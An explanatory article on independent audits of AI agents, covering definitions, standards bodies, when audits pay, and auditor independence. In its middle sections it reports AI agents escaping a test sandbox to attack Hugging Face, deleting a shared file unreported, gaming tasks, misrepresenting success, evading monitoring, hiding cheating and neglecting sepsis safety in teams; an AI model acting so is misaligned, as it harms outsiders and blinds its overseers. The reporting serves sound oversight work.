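# Independent audits of AI agents, and standards bodies as makers of audit tools

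## What an independent audit of an AI agent is

An independent audit of an AI agent examines how well the agent and the organisation behind it meet stated criteria. The auditor, who is outside that organisation's control and has no stake in its interests, reports a conclusion. The organisation is the auditee, whether it built the agent or only runs one that another company built. Accountants have long examined company accounts on these terms. According to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a growing number of US policymakers, industry leaders and advocates want outsiders to examine AI systems too.

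Those outsiders currently have little information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents from public documents and correspondence with developers. It found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety. For only four agents had the developer published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the language model inside it. Developers may well run tests that they don't publish, but a buyer or a regulator has to take their word for the results.

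### Agents by degree

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and acting with limited human supervision. No sharp line separates agents from other software, and Chan, Salganik and colleagues declined to draw one in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). They instead named four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no person in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if it were designed to achieve a measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another or on predictions about the future.

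A purchasing agent, for example, ranks high on all four characteristics. A manufacturer connects it to a mailbox, the order records and a bank account, and instructs it to pay valid supplier invoices on time and take worthwhile early-payment discounts, without listing the checks to make. The agent looks up the purchase order, emails the supplier about a discrepancy, delays one payment so that the manufacturer can afford to take a larger discount next week, and sends the money without a clerk's involvement. A classifier that scores loan applications ranks low on most of the characteristics, because it takes in one application and returns one number, and a loan officer makes the decision. Both systems are goal-directed, however, because engineers trained the classifier towards a measurable objective too.

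Running unattended does not by itself make a system an agent. Chan and colleagues gave the example of factory robots, which can work for long stretches without an operator but do only their assigned task. A script that pays a fixed rent on the first of each month is also limited in this way. Agency also depends on how a model is used. If the lender sends rejection letters automatically based on the classifier's score, the classifier's impact becomes more direct even though the model has not changed, and an auditor who looked only at the model would miss this.

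The entry test that Staufer and colleagues used for their catalogue can give a yes-or-no answer on whether a system counts as an agent. A system had to make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction, have write access to a computer and a choice of tools, work with little oversight, and adapt to new tasks beyond a single narrow function. The purchasing agent meets every condition except perhaps the last. That condition suits a catalogue of general-purpose products, but failing it should not exempt a system from audit, because an agent that only pays invoices can still empty a bank account.

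The degree of agency changes what an auditor has to look at. For the classifier, a table of applications, scores and later repayments is most of what the auditor needs. The purchasing agent leaves a trail of emails, look-ups and transfers, some of which it writes itself. As Zhao (2026) observed in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, only the record of a run shows what an agent did, so a configuration file, which can show what the agent could do, is no substitute for that record.

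### How an audit differs from a test or a certificate

Writers on AI use the word "audit" loosely. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to internal reviews, external reviews and red-teaming. Certifiers and test laboratories have a stricter vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It defines an audit as a process of obtaining information about something and judging objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. The requirements are set first so that the auditor knows what information to collect. Reading the purchasing agent's logs and only then deciding what counts as a violation is not an audit in this sense.

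The ISO/IEC definition of an audit does not require independence, so a company's own staff can perform one. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) does include independence in its definition. Because the two definitions differ on this point, the word "independent" in "independent audit" is necessary.

"Evaluation" probably causes more confusion than any other word in the field. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation operating it. In a narrower sense, which is easier to distinguish from "audit", an evaluation is a test that measures what a model or agent does. A result such as "the agent handled 480 of 500 test invoices correctly" is one piece of evidence. An auditor still has to determine whether 480 is enough under the agreed criteria, and whether the tested version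 is the one now paying invoices. Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, also supplies evidence. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one shows much less, because a better team might have succeeded.

ISO and IEC distinguish "verification", which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from "validation", which confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. An auditor could verify that the agent paid no unapproved invoices in March, but could at best validate the claim that the agent is safe to connect to a second bank account.

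Certification is a written statement by a third party that something meets a named standard. If an agent fails, a certifier issues no certificate, whereas an audit can report the failure. ISO/IEC add that certification gives no legal guarantee by itself. A vendor's statement about its own product is called a "declaration". Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial, so calling an agent "accredited" misuses the term.

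For the purchasing agent, the work divides like this:

| Activity | What it would examine | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How the agent handles 500 test invoices, some with wrong amounts or duplicate numbers | An error rate |
| Red-teaming | Whether a forged invoice with hidden instructions can make the agent pay an attacker | A list of attacks that worked |
| Independent audit | Whether every payment in March met the company's payment policy, on evidence from the bank, the approval system and the agent's log | A reported conclusion, favourable or not |
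| Certification | Whether the agent, or the company's way of managing it, meets a named standard | A certificate with a stated scope |
| Accreditation | Whether the certifier has the competence and impartiality to judge such systems | Recognition of the certifier |

The ISO/IEC vocabulary also sorts reviews by who performs them. Suppose a software vendor sells the purchasing agent to the manufacturer. The vendor's examination of its own agent is a first-party review. The manufacturer's examination before it signs the contract is a second-party review, because the manufacturer has an interest as a user. An outside firm that is independent of the vendor and has no interest in using the agent performs a third-party review. If the vendor hires a consultant but controls the consultant's work, the review is still first-party.

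Regulators don't fit this scheme well. ISO and IEC list them among the organisations that can represent users, which makes their reviews second-party, but ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. A contract or law that calls for a "third-party audit" would be clearer if it named the relationships it rules out. The distinction matters to people who read the results, since Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the findings. Independence is also a matter of degree, and depends partly on who pays for the audit.

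### System standards, audit standards and audit tools

Someone who wants assurance that a company's agent logs every payment may need any one of three products, and can easily ask for one and receive another.

A system standard sets out what an AI system or its operator must do. For example, it might require the operator to record every payment the agent makes, with the payee, amount, time and approval. Laws contain similar requirements, usually in more general terms. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for instance, a high-risk system must be able to keep logs without anyone's help, but as Zhao points out, the article does not specify which records settle a given claim. The Act also classifies systems by use, not by degree of agency, so the loan classifier is high-risk and the purchasing agent probably is not.

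An audit standard sets out how an audit must be done or who may do it, and Manheim and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two. A standard for auditing payment logs might require the auditor to compare the log with a record that the agent cannot write to, to report what share of payments the comparison covered, and to have had no part in building the log. ISO's guidelines, published in a new edition in May 2026, are an existing and far more general example. They cover planning, collecting and verifying information, and reporting, for audits of management systems in organisations of any size or type. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the requirements for audits that lead to a certificate.

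An audit tool is something an auditor can run or fill in. For payment logs, it could be a short program that compares the log with the bank statement and lists every entry in either one that has no match in the other. This would apply Zhao's rule for checking the claim "Every external action is logged", which is to reconcile the log in both directions with an independent record that every relevant action must reach. Checking from the log finds entries for payments that never went out, and checking from the bank statement finds payments the agent never logged. The program would still miss a payment from an account unknown to the auditor, because that payment would appear in neither record. Zhao also supplies a worksheet on which the auditor fixes the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and their writers, and the decision rule before opening any record.

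Without a common tool, two auditors can follow the same standards and still disagree. One might check fifty payments by hand and find nothing wrong, while the other matches all nine thousand and finds six missing from the log. Verma and colleagues count the lack of standardised audit tools among the obstacles to auditing AI. It is debatable whether standards bodies should supply them. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), argues against this and would leave practical guides and open-source tools to community initiatives outside the formal process of agreeing requirements.

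### The bodies that write the standards

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the artificial intelligence subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities and governments. Its standards include ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

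The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical rules that computers use to exchange data on the internet. It has no formal membership, so anyone may join a working group, and people take part as individuals rather than as national delegates. Its standards bind only those who choose, or agree by contract, to implement them. An Internet-Draft is a working document submitted to the IETF and is not a standard. One current draft on agent authorisation contains the word "MUST" in capitals. Zhao explains that the word marks a requirement for software that implements the draft and does not create a legal duty.

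CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, run a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Their members are the national standards bodies of the EU countries and several neighbours, which must adopt each finished European standard as a national one. For instance, BSI's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) is the British edition of the ISO guidelines, which CEN approved as a European standard on 14 May 2026. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but the AI Act gives them a reason to follow some. According to ICC, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on the Act's high-risk provisions. Once the EU cites one of these in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

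The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce and, unlike ISO, has no members. It houses a centre once called the US AI Safety Institute and later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its current name, given on its NIST web page, is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name follows a presidential order that renamed AI "super intelligence", as Dinner (2026) reported in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. The centre tests models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its work on agents, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, also produces voluntary guidelines.

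## Deciding whether an outside audit is needed

Most of these standards are voluntary, so a company that runs an AI agent usually has to decide for itself whether to bring in an outside auditor. An audit takes money and staff time and opens confidential records to strangers, and many agents don't justify it. The case for auditing an agent has five premises:

1. The agent can cause effects that are costly or hard to reverse.
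2. People outside the company cannot see how it behaves.
3. The people who can see have an interest in a favourable verdict.
4. An outsider with access would find materially more than they do.
5. What the outsider finds is worth more than the audit costs.

An outside audit is needed only if all five conditions hold. A company that can easily undo everything its agent does, for example, has little reason to hire an auditor, even if nobody outside the company can see how the agent behaves.

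Brundage and colleagues give two main motives for auditing the developers of the most capable models. Audits can make the systems safer and more secure, and they can give investors and customers sound reasons to rely on them. Brundage and colleagues add that audits could help insurers price risk, support international stability, and hold companies accountable for the risks they create. They leave out companies that only deploy other firms' systems, so applying their arguments to a manufacturer that uses an AI purchasing agent takes some extrapolation.

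### Costly and irreversible effects

Agents have already harmed outsiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark in July 2026 escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents attacked it over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Agents can also do damage during routine office work. In one test that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

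A company can decide whether its own agent needs an outside audit by listing what the agent's passwords and permissions allow. A purchasing agent that can send $200,000 without approval can lose that much in an afternoon, even though most losses elsewhere have been small so far. The forum post *Your AIs Don't Do What You Want* compiles more than three thousand examples of agents gaming their tasks in real use, the worst of which cost thousands of dollars. According to the post, losses are small because companies still give agents small jobs, which implies that losses will grow as the jobs do. A company can assess its own agent without relying on that forecast.

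The same list may suggest a cheaper remedy than an audit. If the manufacturer caps daily payments, or has a clerk approve any payment to a new bank account, the worst case may no longer be serious enough to justify an audit.

### What outsiders can see

The catalogue by Staufer and colleagues showed that developers publish little about the safety of their agents, but outsiders can test many of the underlying models. The security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the person or program scoring it instead of doing the job properly.

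Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios, running each variant five times, and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, at 62.8%, as Faisal reports. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that wide, although the figures for single models are rough. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A buyer can't judge a model by its maker either, because Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%. One benchmark also can't replace another, since Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

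So a buyer can now learn a good deal about a model without its maker's help, but still can't see the agent at work with its own tools, instructions and bank account. Buyers also can't examine some models at all. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

Records of real use fill part of the gap when somebody shares them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it had failed to convert, which nobody could have found without the session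 record. Asking the agent is a poor substitute for such records. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it.

### Teams of agents

A good score for a single agent is also a poor guide to how a team of agents will behave, even if every member runs on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders on the same jobs. One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

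No software could meet both goals. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Those treatments alone would cost an average of $1,080 across all 100 patients. The finished software therefore showed which goal the agents had favoured.

With three of the five Claude models in the study, the teams' software missed far more sepsis cases than the single agents' software did. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. The gap was five points or less for the two weaker models. When the job was a news recommender that had to trade misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. In ten consulting assignments, teams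 running on Opus 4.1 wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent did, while most of the other models showed smaller gaps. An operator could not have predicted these gaps from the single agent's results.

Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own modules, ran the complete system less often, and did less about the harm they noticed. After the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to about 4 points. This evidence is weakened because the AI model that labelled these behaviours was given each run's outcome beforehand, although it had to support its labels with quotes from the transcripts. On the recommender, the same behaviours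 consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give one coder responsibility for the whole system's safety and authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write a safety specification first. The study covers only Claude models. Its software jobs force a choice between safety and business goals, so the gaps may be smaller where the two don't conflict.

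Cheating can also spread within a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. An auditor therefore has to examine the full team of agents as deployed, including who is responsible for what and which messages the agents share. Usually only the operator can provide that access.

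### The interests of insiders

Developers decide whether their own systems are safe enough to release while they compete on capability, speed and market share. Brundage and colleagues argue that this pressures safety staff to narrow their checks or approve a release too early. They compare the situation to the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which they blame on excessive self-certification. Close-knit teams may also stop voicing doubts even without this pressure.

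A company that pays for its agent's mistakes has good reason to look for them. If the purchasing agent pays a forged invoice, the manufacturer loses the money, and its finance director would want to know. The conflict of interest is much greater when the harm falls on someone else, as it did on Hugging Face. It is also greater for the vendor, because its customers bear the cost of a fault, while admitting the fault may lose the vendor sales.

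Insiders sometimes publish unwelcome findings. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI released its own report on the attack on 26 August 2026, the same day two independent research firms released theirs. By then, however, Hugging Face had already made the attack public. Hiring an outside auditor reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because the auditor may depend on the auditee's fees.

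### What access adds

The Hugging Face case seems to show how much outsiders can add. Before the August reports, the public account was that one or two agents had attacked the company. The figure of 700 comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. But OpenAI was also investigating, and it says the outsiders' work informed its own analysis, so nobody can tell what it would have found alone.

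Brundage and colleagues offer more direct evidence. Government testers in the UK and the US found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* provides a good argument for leaving audits to insiders. It collects cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived people, and no agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch every one of these incidents if companies applied it. But the collection can include only incidents that somebody noticed, so an agent that successfully hid what it did would probably be missing from it. A company may also have a monitoring system that nobody has switched on for some agents, or whose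 alerts nobody reads, and an outsider can check both fairly easily.

None of this helps an outsider who sees only what an ordinary customer sees, which is the position of most evaluators today, according to Brundage and colleagues. An outside audit isn't worth paying for if the company won't open its records to the auditor.

### Gain and cost

A rough calculation helps to show when an audit pays. Let p be the probability that the agent has a serious fault, d the added probability that an outside audit finds the fault in time for someone to fix it, L the loss the fault would otherwise cause, and C the full cost of the audit. The audit is worth buying if

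p × d × L > C.

If the manufacturer puts p at 5%, d at 40% and L at $500,000, the audit is worth up to $10,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody can yet estimate p or d well for a real agent, but anyone using the formula has to say whose losses they are counting. The manufacturer may count only its own, while a regulator would add those of suppliers and customers. The formula also leaves out the value of a favourable result to buyers, who could rely on one shared audit instead of each testing the product.

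Immature evaluation science lowers d. CDT warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and attempts to count cheating on hacking tests support this. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found cheating in 37.1% of passed attempts across 22 models, and contrasts this with an earlier NIST finding of 0.3% of logs. The two figures use different denominators, so the gap between them exaggerates the disagreement. Even so, NIST describes its counts as the cheating its tool detected, not as absolute rates, and the UK AI Security Institute treats its results as lower bounds.

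This is a strong objection to any audit meant to determine whether an agent is "safe". It is much weaker against narrow claims about past events. For example, comparing the purchasing agent's log with the bank statement is bookkeeping and requires no new science.

A favourable result can also do harm if it gives false comfort. Brundage and colleagues point to financial auditing, where the public believes that an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. They add that changes to an AI system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, though this helps only if people read the conditions. If the manufacturer would dismiss the clerk who approves large payments after a good report, the audit could leave it worse off.

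Giving auditors access creates security risks, because an auditor who holds customer data or a model's internal files is another target for thieves. Companies already manage this risk with accountants and with the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The risk also depends on what the audit is checking. An auditor checking March's payments needs some logs and bank records but not the model's internal files.

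Small firms find audits hardest to afford. Requiring every operator to commission a full audit would favour large companies, while a voluntary system puts careful firms at a disadvantage against rivals that skip the expense. Auditing shared components once would solve part of this problem. If the vendor commissions an audit of the purchasing agent and gives the report to all its customers, each manufacturer has to check only its own settings, permissions and payment records. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Small firms can't arrange an audit of the model, so their auditors should state what they took on trust. A firm that can't afford even a limited audit can still restrict what its agent may do.

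### Alternatives to an outside audit

Internal review is quicker and cheaper than an outside audit, and insiders already have access to everything. Any operator of a consequential agent needs internal review anyway. Verma and colleagues describe how internal auditors check data and code and help developers improve a system before release, when faults are easier to fix. An operator can also reserve outsiders for the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log all incidents of agent misbehaviour, investigate the most serious ones in depth, and have independent researchers conduct or at least review those investigations.

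Liability gives a company a reason to care about other people's losses. But courts act after the harm, the victim has to show what the agent did, and a company can't pay out more than it has. Brundage and colleagues add that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying advanced AI. An audit can help by recording what a company checked beforehand, so audits and liability probably work better together than either alone.

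Insurers have their own money at stake, so they may insist on precautions. But some exclude AI-related harm altogether because they know too little about the risks. Audits are one way to get them the data they lack, so insurance is more likely to increase demand for audits than to replace them.

Government inspectors don't depend on the auditee for fees, and a law can let them compel a company to hand over records, which no hired auditor can do. They can also find serious problems. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports on a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want private auditors to do most of the auditing under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that one institution should not hold all the power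 over AI oversight. Several of these authors work for organisations that test, assess or insure AI systems and could gain from such a market. Their point about expertise is fair, but it is weaker for a purchasing agent, because an ordinary government inspector could learn to read its payment records.

### Which agents warrant an outside audit

A reasonable rule of thumb is to bring in an outside auditor if the agent can cause a serious, hard-to-reverse loss without a person's approval and the people who would bear that loss can't check the records themselves. If they can check the records, internal review is usually enough.

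An outside audit would be a poor use of money for an agent that drafts replies to customers' emails for an employee to read and send. The agent can waste time or suggest something false, but the employee can catch a bad draft before it reaches the customer. The company should still read a sample of the sent replies now and then, because employees who see hundreds of good drafts may stop reading them carefully.

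Whether the purchasing agent needs an outside audit is harder to decide. It sends money that may be impossible to recover, but the manufacturer would bear most of the loss and can check the log against its own bank statements. If the payment limit is low, an internal review by someone outside the purchasing department should be enough. An outside audit becomes worthwhile if the limit rises to a sum that could endanger the business, since lenders and suppliers would then share the loss without being able to see the records. The vendor has a stronger case for commissioning an outside audit, because many customers rely on what it says about the same product.

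Suppose a hospital uses a team of agents to read patients' records overnight and order treatment without waiting for a doctor. A missed case of sepsis can kill, patients can't check the system themselves, and the hospital and its vendor both want a favorable result. The team needs an outside audit before it treats anyone, and another whenever the hospital changes the model or how the agents divide the work. The auditor should test the whole team on cases like the hospital's own, with access to the full records. If the hospital or the vendor refuses that access, a doctor should approve every order.

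## Choosing the auditor and testing its independence

A company that decides to pay for an outside audit may struggle to find a clearly qualified auditor. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, pointed out that Illinois's AI safety law requires audits by a profession that does not yet exist. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing how the parts of AI systems work together, found that over half the documents did not specify an auditor's role. Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. But about two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals, so their designers may not have needed to choose an auditor yet.

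### Who could do the work

The candidates differ in what they know, what they can see, whom they need to please and how much work they can take on:

| Candidate | Expertise | Access | Incentives | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting or certification firm | Strong on evidence and controls, often weak on model behaviour | By contract | The auditee usually pays | Large, but few AI specialists |
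| Specialist evaluator | Strong on model behaviour and attacks | By negotiation with the developer | Needs the developer's goodwill | Very small |
| Government institute | Strong in some countries | By voluntary agreement, or by law where one exists | No fees from the auditee, but open to political pressure | Depends on its budget |
| Insurer | Strong on pricing losses, hires others for technical work | Can make access a condition of cover | Pays for failures that its policy covers | Small while many insurers avoid AI risks |
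| Academic team | Strong on methods and particular topics | Mostly public products | Free to publish, unless a company funds the work | Small and often slow |
| AI agent | Fast at routine checks, uneven on judgement | Whatever its operator provides | Those of its operator | Large, but copies share mistakes |

An auditor of AI agents has to know how to gather evidence and reach a defensible opinion, and also how models behave and fail. The audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms showed that one firm can rarely do both. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) recalls that the Big Four accounting firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process and followed its own policies, but that the field was not ready to judge how the platforms' algorithms behaved. Brown, who writes for the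 audit firm BABL AI, mainly blames a lack of agreed criteria, but also thinks too few auditors have both sets of skills.

An accounting firm could therefore judge whether the purchasing agent's payments in March met the manufacturer's policy. It would probably need help to find out whether a forged invoice with hidden instructions could hijack the agent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor should hire specialists to fill such gaps and take responsibility for the whole audit. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accountants' body AICPA (American Institute of CPAs) and the certifier AIUC already offer a similar combination. An accountant examines a company's controls, and testers run technical tests on its agents every quarter.

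Access depends largely on who owns the records. The manufacturer can open its payment records to any auditor, but it can't give access to the vendor's model. Developers negotiate access case by case, often under confidential contracts. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, from a US telecommunications agency, warned that nondisclosure agreements can limit what outside testers share with the public. An academic team that uses only public products avoids this problem but doesn't see the logs.

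Auditors' capacity is the tightest limit on audits of the most capable models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of such models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

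There are also few companies to audit at that level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five leading developers and suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. The government agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. The argument for government assessment is reasonable for five developers, but no government institute could audit thousands of manufacturers that use AI purchasing agents. Apart from AI agents, accounting and certification firms are the only candidates with close to enough staff to do that.

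An AI agent could check all nine thousand of the manufacturer's payments instead of a sample. But a British regulator's review of the six largest UK audit firms, cited in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), found that none of them formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems gather evidence but would require the audit opinion to be signed by a named person with the authority to withhold it.

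### Whether a standards body should audit against its own standard

A standards body seems well suited to auditing AI agents because its experts know what each requirement means. Auditing would also show them which requirements nobody can test. But a body that audits against its own standard has an incentive to show that the standard works. If it charges for audits, it also gains from writing standards that require more of them. Experts who missed an important risk when they wrote the standard will probably miss it again during the audit.

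A more basic objection to an audit by SC 42 or the IETF is that many of the people who write their standards work for the companies that would be audited. Employees of the audited company and its competitors would therefore decide the result. Neither body has inspectors, and ISO writes standards but leaves certification to other organisations.

Some organisations combine the roles. BSI, for example, publishes British standards and also sells certification, through separate parts of its business. Separate staff and accounts reduce the conflict of interest, and an outside accreditor can check that the separation is real.

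A safer role for a standard-setter is to oversee auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the firms that audit US public companies. This body could write auditing standards, certify auditors, inspect their work and withdraw their credentials. It would not issue verdicts on AI companies, so it would have less reason to defend any particular result. SC 42 or the IETF could also test a draft audit tool on volunteers' systems, as long as nobody treats the results as a certificate.

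### Commitments that leave independence undefined

Six AI companies that signed a White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). The pledge is voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Working auditors complain that it also lets the companies decide who counts as an auditor.

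Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Customers could easily mistake that report for an endorsement of the whole system. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules for auditors, arguing that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

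Both firms would profit from such rules, since strict qualifications would bring work to established, accredited firms and could shut out small evaluators that know more about models. But the gap is real. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), published in Human Resources Director, a trade publication that doesn't sell audits, also notes that the accord names no auditors and is not legally binding.

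Brown partly disagrees with the complaint. Brown thinks the accounting profession long ago settled what independence means, and that AI auditors can use ISAE 3000, an existing international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. The standard requires the auditor to be competent and independent of the organisation responsible for what is being audited. Brown worries that people who invent new definitions of independence for AI will end up with weaker ones, and would rather they worked on technical criteria. BABL AI sells audits and trains auditors, so Brown has a commercial interest too.

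The accountants' rules are not entirely settled either. In August 2026 the AICPA was considering how private equity investment and technology affect its independence rules (Cohn, 2026, *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*). The larger problem is that existing rules help only when they bind the auditor. A developer can satisfy the accord's wording whether its auditor follows ISAE 3000 or no standard at all. Anyone commissioning an audit can close this gap by requiring specific independence rules in the contract.

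### When the auditee picks and pays

Even when an auditor follows such rules, the company it examines usually pays its fee. For this reason, the AI Now Institute classifies hired audit providers, including PwC and Deloitte, as second-party auditors, though most companies would call them third parties.

Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they judge, they may favour the client without noticing it, and can end up approving companies without real scrutiny. They say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Making the fee independent of the verdict is necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may still expect to lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

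The need for future access can weaken an auditor's independence in the same way as the prospect of future fees. A non-profit evaluator that charges nothing still needs the developer to let it test the next model. Developers take part voluntarily and largely set the terms, so an evaluator may soften its conclusions to keep its access. Changing who pays will not remove this pressure unless the auditor also has a right to access.

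A common safeguard caps the share of an audit firm's annual fees that may come from a single client, typically at 10% or 15% in other industries. A firm needs at least seven clients of equal size to meet a 15% cap, and ten to meet a 10% cap. There are only about five leading AI developers, so an evaluator that audited only those companies would exceed both caps. Brundage and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that AI may need a higher cap, or that audit firms could take on other clients. An accounting firm with hundreds of customers could audit the purchasing agent and easily stay under either cap.

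Several remedies go further by changing who pays or chooses the auditor. With pooled fees, every company pays into a fund, and a regulator or industry body pays the auditors from it, so an auditor never bills the company it audits. But if the industry runs the fund, its members may all prefer lenient auditors, so a body that answers to the public should control it. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, by large customers in high-stakes sectors, or by a mixture of these. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because both have reasons to want an accurate answer. However, an insurer has a stake only in the losses it covers, and it may use what it learns to set prices without telling anyone else.

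A regulator, lender or insurer can pick the auditor from a list of qualified firms, instead of letting the auditee choose. This can work even if the auditee still pays, because a firm can't win business by being lenient. The list has to be long enough to include a firm that understands the system being audited.

Rotation limits how long an auditor can keep a client. US rules make the lead partner on a public company's audit step down after five years, and EU law limits how long a listed company can keep the same audit firm. But each new auditor has to learn the system from scratch, and with only a handful of specialist evaluators, rotation might just mean that they swap clients.

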